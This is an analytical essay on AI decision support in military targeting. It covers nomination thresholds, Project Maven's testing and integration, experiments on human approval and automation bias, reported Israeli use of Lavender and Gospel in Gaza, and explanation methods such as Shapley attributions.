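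Suppose an army wants to find 30,000 fighters among 1,000,000 adults. Assume for simplicity that it may lawfully attack all the fighters and none of the other 970,000 people. With a loose threshold, the software finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. With a strict threshold, it finds 70 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
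|---|---|---|
| Fighters named | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Others wrongly named | 19,400 | 4,850 |
| Total names | 46,400 | 25,850 |
| Share of names that are correct | 58% | 81% |
| Share of all adults classified correctly | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The loose threshold produces so many wrong names because 2 per cent of 970,000 people is 19,400. The last row does not show this problem. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its software classifies 97.8 per cent of people correctly, even though 42 per cent of the names on its list are wrong. Software that named nobody would still classify 97 per cent of people correctly.

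The strict threshold falsely nominates 14,550 fewer people but misses 6,000 more fighters. Choosing between the thresholds means weighing military need against risk to civilians, yet an engineer may make the choice while tuning the software. The officer who later receives a single name can't tell from it how many wrong names the threshold lets through.

The share of correct names also depends on where the army uses the software. In a city of the same size with only 10,000 fighters, the same model and loose threshold would yield 9,000 correct names and 19,800 wrong ones, so only 31 per cent of the list would be correct.

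Now suppose the army returns to the first city and keeps the loose threshold, but changes its definition of "fighter". Of the 19,400 people wrongly named, 10,000 are clerks, drivers and relatives who often contact fighters, and the army now counts such people as fighters. The list has the same 46,400 names, but the army scores 37,000 of them as correct, so the measured share rises from 58 to 80 per cent. The new definition makes none of these nominations more lawful, because it does not change whom the law protects.

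A careful auditor might notice the change in another figure, the share of "fighters" the software finds. If the city has 50,000 such clerks, drivers and relatives, there are now 80,000 "fighters", and that share falls from 90 per cent to 46. But developers could retrain the model on the broader labels, and then both figures might look good.

Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that when people intervened in setting thresholds for Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, they seem to have widened the range of targets instead of questioning it. He relies on journalists' reports about these systems.

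### Precise aim and correct identification

Suchman argues that claims about precise weapons conflate hitting a designated target with correctly identifying a legitimate one. A better weapon or tracking system makes it more likely that the weapon hits the designated target, but doesn't help its users judge whether that target is legitimate.

She compares this with the accuracy of nuclear missiles, which meant hitting a known military installation thousands of miles away. In counterterrorism the enemy wears no uniform, so the target's identity is itself in doubt. For example, better aim would not have saved the 23 unarmed civilians whom American forces killed in the Afghan district of Uruzgan in 2010, because a network of drone crews, analysts and ground troops had wrongly identified them as a threat.

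Suchman also cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on strikes in Pakistan. Of 3,341 people killed by 2015, the bureau counted 52 as high-profile targets, 190 as children and 534 as other civilians. It placed the remaining 2,565 in the category "other". Outsiders therefore could not check the claim of precision in Suchman's second sense for about three quarters of the dead, though this doesn't show that those people were civilians.

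Her conclusion goes much further, stating that no technological solution exists and that automated analysis can only make such operations worse. Work, the founder of Maven, took the opposite view in 2021. He said that misidentification was the biggest cause of inadvertent attacks and that the United States had a moral duty to find out whether AI could reduce it. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team claimed that Maven would have saved the ten civilians killed in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul if Google's resistance had not delayed the project.

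Suchman's distinction is sound, but it does not show that automation can only do harm. Software that reliably spots people near a target could prevent some deaths, because a camera can often show whether a person is present. But it usually cannot show whether a driver belongs to an armed group, and a model that recognises his car perfectly does not help the officer find out.

### Testing the software

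Programme leaders decide how much testing is enough, where it takes place and what counts as a correct answer. Manson describes Cukor's decision to send minimally tested systems into live wars as one of his most controversial. Cukor argued that AI would improve, and troops would learn to trust and use it, only if troops had it on the battlefield before it was ready. Manson places the first use in Somalia, although accounts from 2017 place it in the Middle East. She told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less trouble.

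Operators in Somalia found serious faults in the software. It examined each frame of video separately and recognised an object in some frames but not others, so its markings flickered. It also marked far too much. Analysts soon stopped using it, and special operators disconnected it. Cukor was right that real users reveal problems that engineers miss, but analysts watching recorded footage could have noticed the flickering without a live operation.

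The published accuracy figures for Maven are hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine, citing the news site Defense One, reports that a week after combat trials began in December 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus writes that more than half of its detections in the early period in Somalia were wrong. Both could be true if the software found most of the real objects but also mistook many bushes and shadows for objects. Figures reported in 2024 put Maven at about 60 per cent correct and human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps at 84 per cent. None of these figures describes the software in use in late 2026 or measures how often an identified object was a lawful target.

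A test can also repeat the mistakes of the training data. Engineers usually compare the model's output with labels, called "ground truth", that people have given to a separate set of images. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) draws on research showing that algorithms reproduce whatever ground truth their makers construct. If labellers marked every minibus in a region as a troop carrier, in both the training images and the test images, the software could achieve a perfect score while misidentifying school minibuses as troop carriers, and the results would reassure an officer who asked for them.

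### Integrating software into military work

After testing, people have to integrate the software with existing equipment, procedures and staff. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call these people integrators and argue that debates about military AI neglect them. Developers often know little about military or political work, and users often know little about software, so integrators have to understand both fields and translate between the two groups. Nobody notices their work when it goes well, and when something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or user error and overlook the integration.

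Müller and colleagues write about software used to advise leaders on whether to go to war. This is a harder case than target nomination because leaders can seldom learn whether the advice was wrong. Nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, whereas investigators can at least visit the site of an air strike. But both settings have a gap between developers and users.

Much of the improvement in Project Maven's software came from someone who had neither written its algorithms nor approved strikes. After a failure in Somalia, the project sent a person who understood how drone analysts worked to sit with them and adjust the software to their needs. The analysts began using it again, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

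Integrators and their superiors can also change what a system is for. According to Hendrix's interview, Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence bureaucracy and deliver AI directly to the people running operations, and the Maven Smart System does this. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 test of AI targeting by soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps in North Carolina. An AI program searched satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target, the soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Maven was now connecting detections to weapons, three years after its founders had presented it as help for overworked analysts. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) treats the corps' cooperation with technology companies as a positive example for the rest of the armed forces.

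Manson, whose reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, told Hendrix that the developers of the Maven Smart System had counted six points in their decision cycle where humans took part. The system was replacing people with computers at three of these points and turning the person into a supervisor at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike, but fewer people had examined the target by then.

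Her example of a hidden error at this stage is a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that involved no AI. American forces were using a device to call in the strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, it reset the target coordinates to its own position, and the missile struck the Americans using it. Coordinates of a friendly position look like any others, so somebody has to know how the device behaves after a power failure and warn the people who rely on it.

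### Designing the display

Interface designers decide which results reach the officer and in what form. The Maven team debated whether to mark a detected person with a box or a blob. A box leaves the person visible, while a blob could cover a weapon on someone's shoulder. It could as easily cover a child being carried there, and the officer wouldn't know to look for one.

Designers also decide how much uncertainty to show. The flickering boxes in Somalia distracted analysts, but they also showed that the software recognised an object only some of the time. A steady box is easier to watch, but if designers produce it by smoothing over the missing frames, they remove that sign of uncertainty.

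Armed forces have good reasons to simplify. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and a tired officer can't use a screen that displays every doubt about them. An officer of the US Army's V Corps says in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a military news report from DVIDS, that success depends on "reducing complexity at the user level". Müller and colleagues cite a study of American planning software from 2003, in which users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer options.

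A short label can determine how people interpret an image. Suchman describes an aerial photograph that Israel's lawyers showed at the International Court of Justice, with a building labeled "hospital" and a figure labeled as a terrorist. The research group Forensic Architecture concluded that the building was a block of homes outside the hospital grounds. Viewers could not have told this from the photograph. CSIS notes that Maven lets people validate the labels its AI adds. This helps if they have another source of information, but if they have only the same image, they may confirm the AI's mistake.

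### Where people could intervene

Human choices also give people opportunities to prevent errors. Suchman points out in the Los Angeles Review of Books that people supply these systems' input, including the training data, and evaluate their output. Müller and colleagues list ten "pillars" for developers, integrators and users, ranging from defining the problem and handling data to documentation, feedback and emergency planning. They note that developers and users tend to have opposite strengths and weaknesses, so neither group can do all the checking.

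For Maven, this could mean that military lawyers review the categories, labellers learn the purpose and can mark an image as unclear, and a commander approves the threshold after seeing how many misidentifications to expect. Units could repeat the tests whenever they move to a new region. These steps do not depend on an officer spotting the error in the minute before a strike. Allen's account suggests that early intervention can work, because Maven's developers showed unfinished versions to analysts and quickly learned when their approach was wrong. Downey quotes the scholars Goldfarb and Lindsay, who expect AI to make people more important to military power, since someone must still decide what the software should maximise or minimise.

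Using such an opportunity takes both knowledge and power, and many people involved with Maven lacked one or the other. The crowd workers did not know what they were labelling. Google's employees found out and protested, and the company let its contract end in 2019. But Kraus reports that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Integrators may understand a problem and still be unable to get it corrected. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users can overrule them or dismiss those who work as outside consultants.

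Responsibility is also hard to assign after a strike. Just Security argues that software that hasn't malfunctioned does what its makers built it to do, so any fault lies with people. But an operator who did not know about a false assumption can't bear all the blame. The designers may have legal protection, or the problem may never have appeared in tests. The leaders who chose the system are unlikely to face a court martial. Traceability would help if the records covered the choice of labels, categories and threshold.

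The British policy covers these early choices because it applies to a system's whole life cycle, but the Geneva text does not, since it excludes software like Maven that only recommends targets.

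## Does human approval catch a system's errors?

A rule requiring human approval can prevent harm from a bad label, a loose threshold or a misleading display only if the person who approves the strike notices the mistake and refuses. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. Experiments, accidents and accounts from Gaza give some evidence of how often approvers catch errors, though few measure it directly.

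### What an approver needs

To catch the error, the officer whose screen shows a bakery as a rocket store needs time to look beyond the score, and ninety seconds per nomination gives her very little. She also needs information from outside the system. More images from the same drone would show the same lorries and the same warm roof, while a street directory or a call to somebody who knows the district might reveal the bakery. She needs the competence to interpret what she finds, including knowledge of where the software tends to fail, and the authority to refuse a target that her commander wants. Finally, she must not be penalised for refusing. If her superiors count how many targets she clears in a shift, or blame her when somebody later fires a rocket from a building she spared, she has a reason to approve.

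If one condition is missing, the others may not help. An officer who spends half an hour looking at the same photograph still won't learn that the building is a bakery. An officer who does recognise the bakery can't take it off the target list if only her commander has that authority.

*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that debate about the legal duty to verify targets has concentrated on operators' time, knowledge and biases. The experiments described below have a similar focus, and none varied an officer's authority or the penalty for refusing.

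Penalties may matter a lot, because an officer who follows the software can put some of the blame on it, while one who wrongly overrules it takes the blame alone. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this shifting of blame onto the software "moral buffering" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

### Too much trust and too little

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* that automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. The officer who bombs a clinic because no blue box marks it on her map has made an error of omission. Approval is a poor defence against such errors because it draws her attention to what the system shows.

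The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's output despite good evidence that the system is reliable. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

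Human intervention can therefore add errors as well as remove them. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. Her example is F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The analogy with targeting is limited, because engineers can find the best angle for a launch through repeated trials, but nobody can determine that way whether a particular driver belongs to an armed group.

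### Random advice in a drone simulation

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how 135 people responded to unreliable advice during a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

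The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were up to them, but when it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right, little better than chance. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed their answer in most cases of disagreement.

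Because the robot disagreed at random, participants' first answers were probably about as accurate in the rounds where it disagreed as in the others. If so, these figures imply that participants had some sense of when they were wrong, since they gave up roughly 72 per cent of their wrong answers when the robot disagreed, but they also gave up roughly 53 per cent of their right ones.

Participants' doubt about their own answers explains part of this. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way. The symbol was no longer visible, so participants had only their memory to weigh against the robot's advice, whereas an analyst can usually replay a video. Holbrook and colleagues say they intended the task only to make the stakes feel grave, not to model real target identification.

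### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice and were told that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

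People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. Their predicted rate was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they recognise its limits as they learn more.

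But changing an answer can be reasonable. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing, and a person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The survey is therefore better evidence of who tends to defer than of who would catch an error.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 per cent.

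These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI's advice was correct. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates still don't measure how often errors went undetected, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no answer to switch.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful, partly because, as they acknowledge, their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. Their figures for cadets also cover 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. If they did, many of the "rejections"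 came from cadets who had identified the aircraft correctly, received AI advice that matched and kept their answer.

The cadets changed their answer more often when the survey described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it did not (4.6 per cent), while the description made almost no difference among the public. The cadets' response is sensible as long as the description is accurate.

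### Experiments with soldiers

Dobos and colleagues asked 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, the participants decided whether to shoot an approaching person, who carried a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

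Neither correct nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to the participants' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. However, an experiment with 81 people could miss a small effect, and the cadets had a clear task because the rifle or phone was visible.

A much larger experiment also found little sign of excessive trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which he ran with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence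 officers than from software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to a machine. It doesn't show that they catch its errors, because they could be reluctant to approve nominations without being able to tell which ones are wrong. A reviewer who rejected a fifth of nominations at random would look sceptical, but she would remove about a fifth of the correct nominations along with about a fifth of the errors. A commenter on Schneier on Security also wondered whether the soldiers had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

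Approvers must also weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and advice can influence this judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose whether to sacrifice more soldiers or more civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed it again.

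The robot and the human adviser had almost the same effect, so the cadets did not defer more to a machine than to a person. Some cadets may also have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again, since the study had no comparison group that went without advice. Still, the result suggests that if software proposes an acceptable number of civilian deaths, it may influence the officer's own estimate.

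In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when humans kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. He did not measure performance, but if people trust a system more because somebody else is overseeing it, each reviewer in a chain may check less carefully than she would alone.

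### How closely the tasks resemble targeting

The experiments produced such different results partly because participants had different means of checking the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could check the advice against | How they responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people | Their memory of a brief image | Reversed 58% of answers when the robot disagreed |
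| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The aircraft's visible features | Switched to wrong advice in about 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of the rounds that had it |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Video of the person | No detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 military personnel | Information about the proposed strike | More reluctant to approve than with human analysts |

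People seem to rely on advice most when they can't see the answer for themselves, though the comparison is loose because the participants and tasks also differed in other ways. When a man is nominated because of his phone contacts, the officer who must decide whether he belongs to an armed group can't see the answer in a video. Her position is closer to that of Holbrook's participants than to that of the Australian cadets.

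The tasks also differ from targeting in other ways. In the robot and aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A system in service would presumably be wrong less often, which can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The participants also worked alone for a few minutes, without pressure from a commander waiting for targets or a desire to avenge dead colleagues.

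Studies outside targeting give some idea of how working conditions affect people's ability to catch a system's errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31.1 per cent under low time pressure, 45.3 per cent under medium pressure and 44.4 per cent under high pressure. The differences between the levels were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level, so the experiment does not prove that haste makes people miss more errors. But most participants failed to correct the system even when they had more time.

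Fatigue may also distort people's confidence in their judgments. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which automatic cues did not improve the performance of alert participants. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, which would be dangerous in people approving strikes on a night shift.

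### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings, which made it easier for the error to lead to a launch.

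The operators' organisation had made reliance on the machine the normal way of working, so individual operators' excessive trust is only part of the explanation. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish individual from organisational causes, warning that standard procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, an operator who follows her training perfectly can still approve an error.

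The Patriot and Vincennes accidents also call for opposite corrections. More scepticism about the Patriot's output might have saved the aircraft in 2003, but the crew of the Vincennes needed to believe their system. A general instruction to trust machines either less or more would have helped in only one of these cases. Operators need a way to tell which output is wrong, such as a second radar or contact with air traffic controllers.

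### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known accounts of human approval in wartime concern Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scores people as possible militants. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover puts the number of potential targets at 37,000 and the system's known error rate at 10 per cent. Both figures come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officials.

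An investigation excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) describes how officers reviewed targets early in the war. They had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen a person or examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure that the person was male.

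If these accounts are accurate, the review could catch only women listed by mistake, because checking a target's sex can't show whether a man belongs to an armed group. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed, and the check would not have removed any of the men among them. The 10 per cent figure also depends on whom the army counted as a militant, as in the earlier example of the clerks and drivers.

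Some soldiers apparently preferred the machine's judgement. "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism," one told the investigators, according to *Kill Lists* in the London Review of Books. This seems to conflict with the aversion to machine judgement in *Black Box Warfare*, but both may be true. A soldier judging a few invented strikes may be more careful than one who has worked through a long list in the weeks after an attack on his country.

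Gospel, the companion system for buildings, reportedly also works fast. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier +972 report that it generates targets "almost automatically". A source in the Lavender investigation said, "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The Fortune article adds that humans decide the level of oversight.

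The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the computer-generated data is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes, however, that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. Tal Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in targeting deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that Gospel is a tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. He said teams of experts weigh the intelligence, risks, military benefit and legality of an attack.

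Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting to argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human decision was choosing the threshold, and each reviewer worked through a list whose error rate someone else had already approved.

The accounts may also describe different procedures. Experts could have deliberated over a building that Gospel proposed, while officers spent seconds on a low-ranking suspect. Outsiders would need the review logs to find out. But the freedom to disregard a recommendation, which Mimran stresses, is only one condition for catching errors. A commander with that freedom may still have had too little time or independent information.

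### How many errors get through

The share of errors that reviewers catch can depend on their workload, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 40 wrong targets remain. Now suppose the army doubles the number of nominations without adding reviewers. At the same error rate, 200 nominations are wrong. If the hurried reviewers catch only 30 per cent of these, 140 wrong targets remain.

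| | 1,000 nominations a day | 2,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 200 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 60 |
| Errors approved | 40 | 140 |
| Minutes per nomination, with twenty reviewers always on duty | 29 | 14 |

The reviewers still catch 60 errors a day, so all 100 additional errors get through. The catch rates are assumptions, and the face-matching experiment shows that accuracy does not necessarily fall in proportion to review time. But a human approves every target in both columns, so both would satisfy a rule that only requires human approval.

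The last row is based on twenty reviewers working around the clock. Together they supply 28,800 minutes of work a day, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations. With eight-hour shifts, the army would need sixty people for this. If it has only twenty, each working eight hours a day, they have less than ten minutes per nomination, even without breaks. At the 20 seconds per nomination reported from Gaza, a single reviewer could approve all 1,000 in under six hours.

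Twenty people spending 20 seconds on each of the reported 37,000 names would finish in a little over ten hours. At 29 minutes per name, twenty reviewers always on duty would need 37 days. An army that wants the longer review must accept a slower campaign, hire many more reviewers or nominate fewer people.

Better software may not make civilians safer if reviewers come to trust it and catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an improved version makes only 50 errors in 1,000 nominations, but reviewers catch only 20 per cent of them. Forty wrong targets get through, as many as before, although the army has gained 50 correct nominations.

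Armed forces are under pressure to produce more targets with fewer staff. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 presumably did work that software now does well, but some of them could also have noticed that a target was wrong.

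### Training and better review

West Point cadets performed better than the public, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped them resist wrong advice. The comparison can't show why they did better, because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets gave 77 per cent correct answers in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years later. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets seems to have helped, but it may have been selection, general military training or how seriously they took the task.

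Simply warning people that an AI can make mistakes has a limited effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which participants classified samples of dark and light cells. On samples where the AI's recommendation was wrong, people working without its help made errors 4 per cent of the time. The error rate was 35 per cent for people who had its help, and still 32 per cent if the researchers had warned them about AI errors. The warning helped more in a second phase, which tested how far people had adopted the AI's bias. In that phase, the error rate on such samples was 24 per cent without a warning and 15 per cent with one. An on-screen notice that the system can make mistakes may therefore do little when an officer needs it.

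Changing the order of work may help more. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide on their own before seeing the AI's prediction. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most still deferred to the AI. An initial judgement probably helps more if the officer can return to the evidence behind it. She could examine the footage and write down what she sees before the software shows her the label "warehouse", then look again if her notes and the label differ.

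Kahn and colleagues cite a review that supports this approach. It found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. It also found that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend practical guidance and training in how to assess outputs critically. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE proposes simulations in which commanders learn to recognise when a system behaves abnormally. It says that the Israeli military already uses procedural safeguards and encourages personnel to use systems critically, though this is hard to reconcile with the accounts of 20-second reviews.

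At the congressional hearing, Mysyshyn called for tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt a system. In such a test, an army could mix target nominations it knows are wrong with correct ones and count how many of each the reviewers reject. Repeating the test with longer lists and tired staff would show how many targets a day the reviewers can handle before they start to miss errors.

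## What can an explanation of an AI output tell an operator?

An officer who can see why software nominated a building may notice a mistake that a bare score would hide. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a large programme based on this hope. The agency conceived it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to enable users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes work on models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present explanations, and the psychology of effective explanations.

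Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list the questions a user might ask about a system, including why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Most explanation methods address why the system did one thing and not another. The questions about success, failure and trust concern the system's record over many cases, which an explanation of a single output can't supply.

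The programme's results were mixed. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a paper from one of its teams, reports that many AI programs that had seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation. People also formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how the AI worked, and these ideas were often hard to correct.

### What each method reports

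In the example of the bakery that a neural network nominated as a rocket store with a score of 0.91, a saliency map would colour the parts of the image that most influenced the score. One way to make such a map is to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. If the map highlighted the roof, the officer would know where the most influential pixels were, but not which property of the roof affected the score. The roof's heat, its shape or the material of its tiles could all produce the same map.

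Feature attribution gives each input a number showing how much it contributed to the score. It suits models whose inputs have names, such as "lorries between midnight and four" or "distance to a launch site". The officer gets a short ranked list, which she can read faster than an image.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with four lorries instead of six, the building would not have been nominated". The officer can check that input by counting the lorries again. But a cooler roof might also have prevented the nomination, and the software's designers have to decide which change she sees. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) groups counterfactuals with their logical opposite, "anchors", which are conditions that keep the prediction the same even if other inputs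 change. It also describes explanations by example, in which the software shows similar cases from its data.

The officer can read the points rule for lorries, roof temperature and distance without a separate explanation, and the same is true of a short decision tree. But the rule requires a count of the lorries, and if a neural network produces that count from drone footage, the officer can't read how the network reached it.

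Language models can write their reasons in ordinary sentences. Reasoning models produce a long working text before they answer, and a user may be able to read it or a summary. Wood and colleagues note Palantir's claim that people can question its MetaConstellation platform in plain English to clarify its outputs. Such text is easy to understand, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe the calculation that led to the answer. If one model explains another model's score, it may have no access to the calculation behind that score.

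### A worked attribution

The best-known attribution method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In an invented example, a model scores people as possible fighters using two signals, frequent calls to a number on a watch list (A) and three changes of address in two months (B). The score is 0.1 with neither signal, 0.4 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

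A man has both signals, A and B, so his score is 0.9. How much A adds depends on whether we add it before or after B. Shapley's method averages this amount over every possible order.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two credits add up to 0.8, the difference between the man's score and the score of someone with neither signal. Separately the signals would add 0.3 and 0.2, so the combination contributes another 0.3, which the method splits equally between them. An officer who sees only the credits can't tell how much the combination matters. If the threshold for nomination is 0.5, the man would come off the list if either signal turned out to be wrong, and a counterfactual would show her this more clearly.

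The credits also depend on whom the method compares the man with. Suppose the developers compare him with a typical displaced person, who has also moved three times but does not call the watched number. B is then the same for both people, so it gets no credit. The typical person scores 0.3 and the man still scores 0.9, so A gets the whole difference of 0.6. Both attributions are exact and describe the same man and the same model, so an officer needs to know the comparison before she can interpret the numbers.

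Two signals have only four combinations to score, but twenty have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values for larger models.

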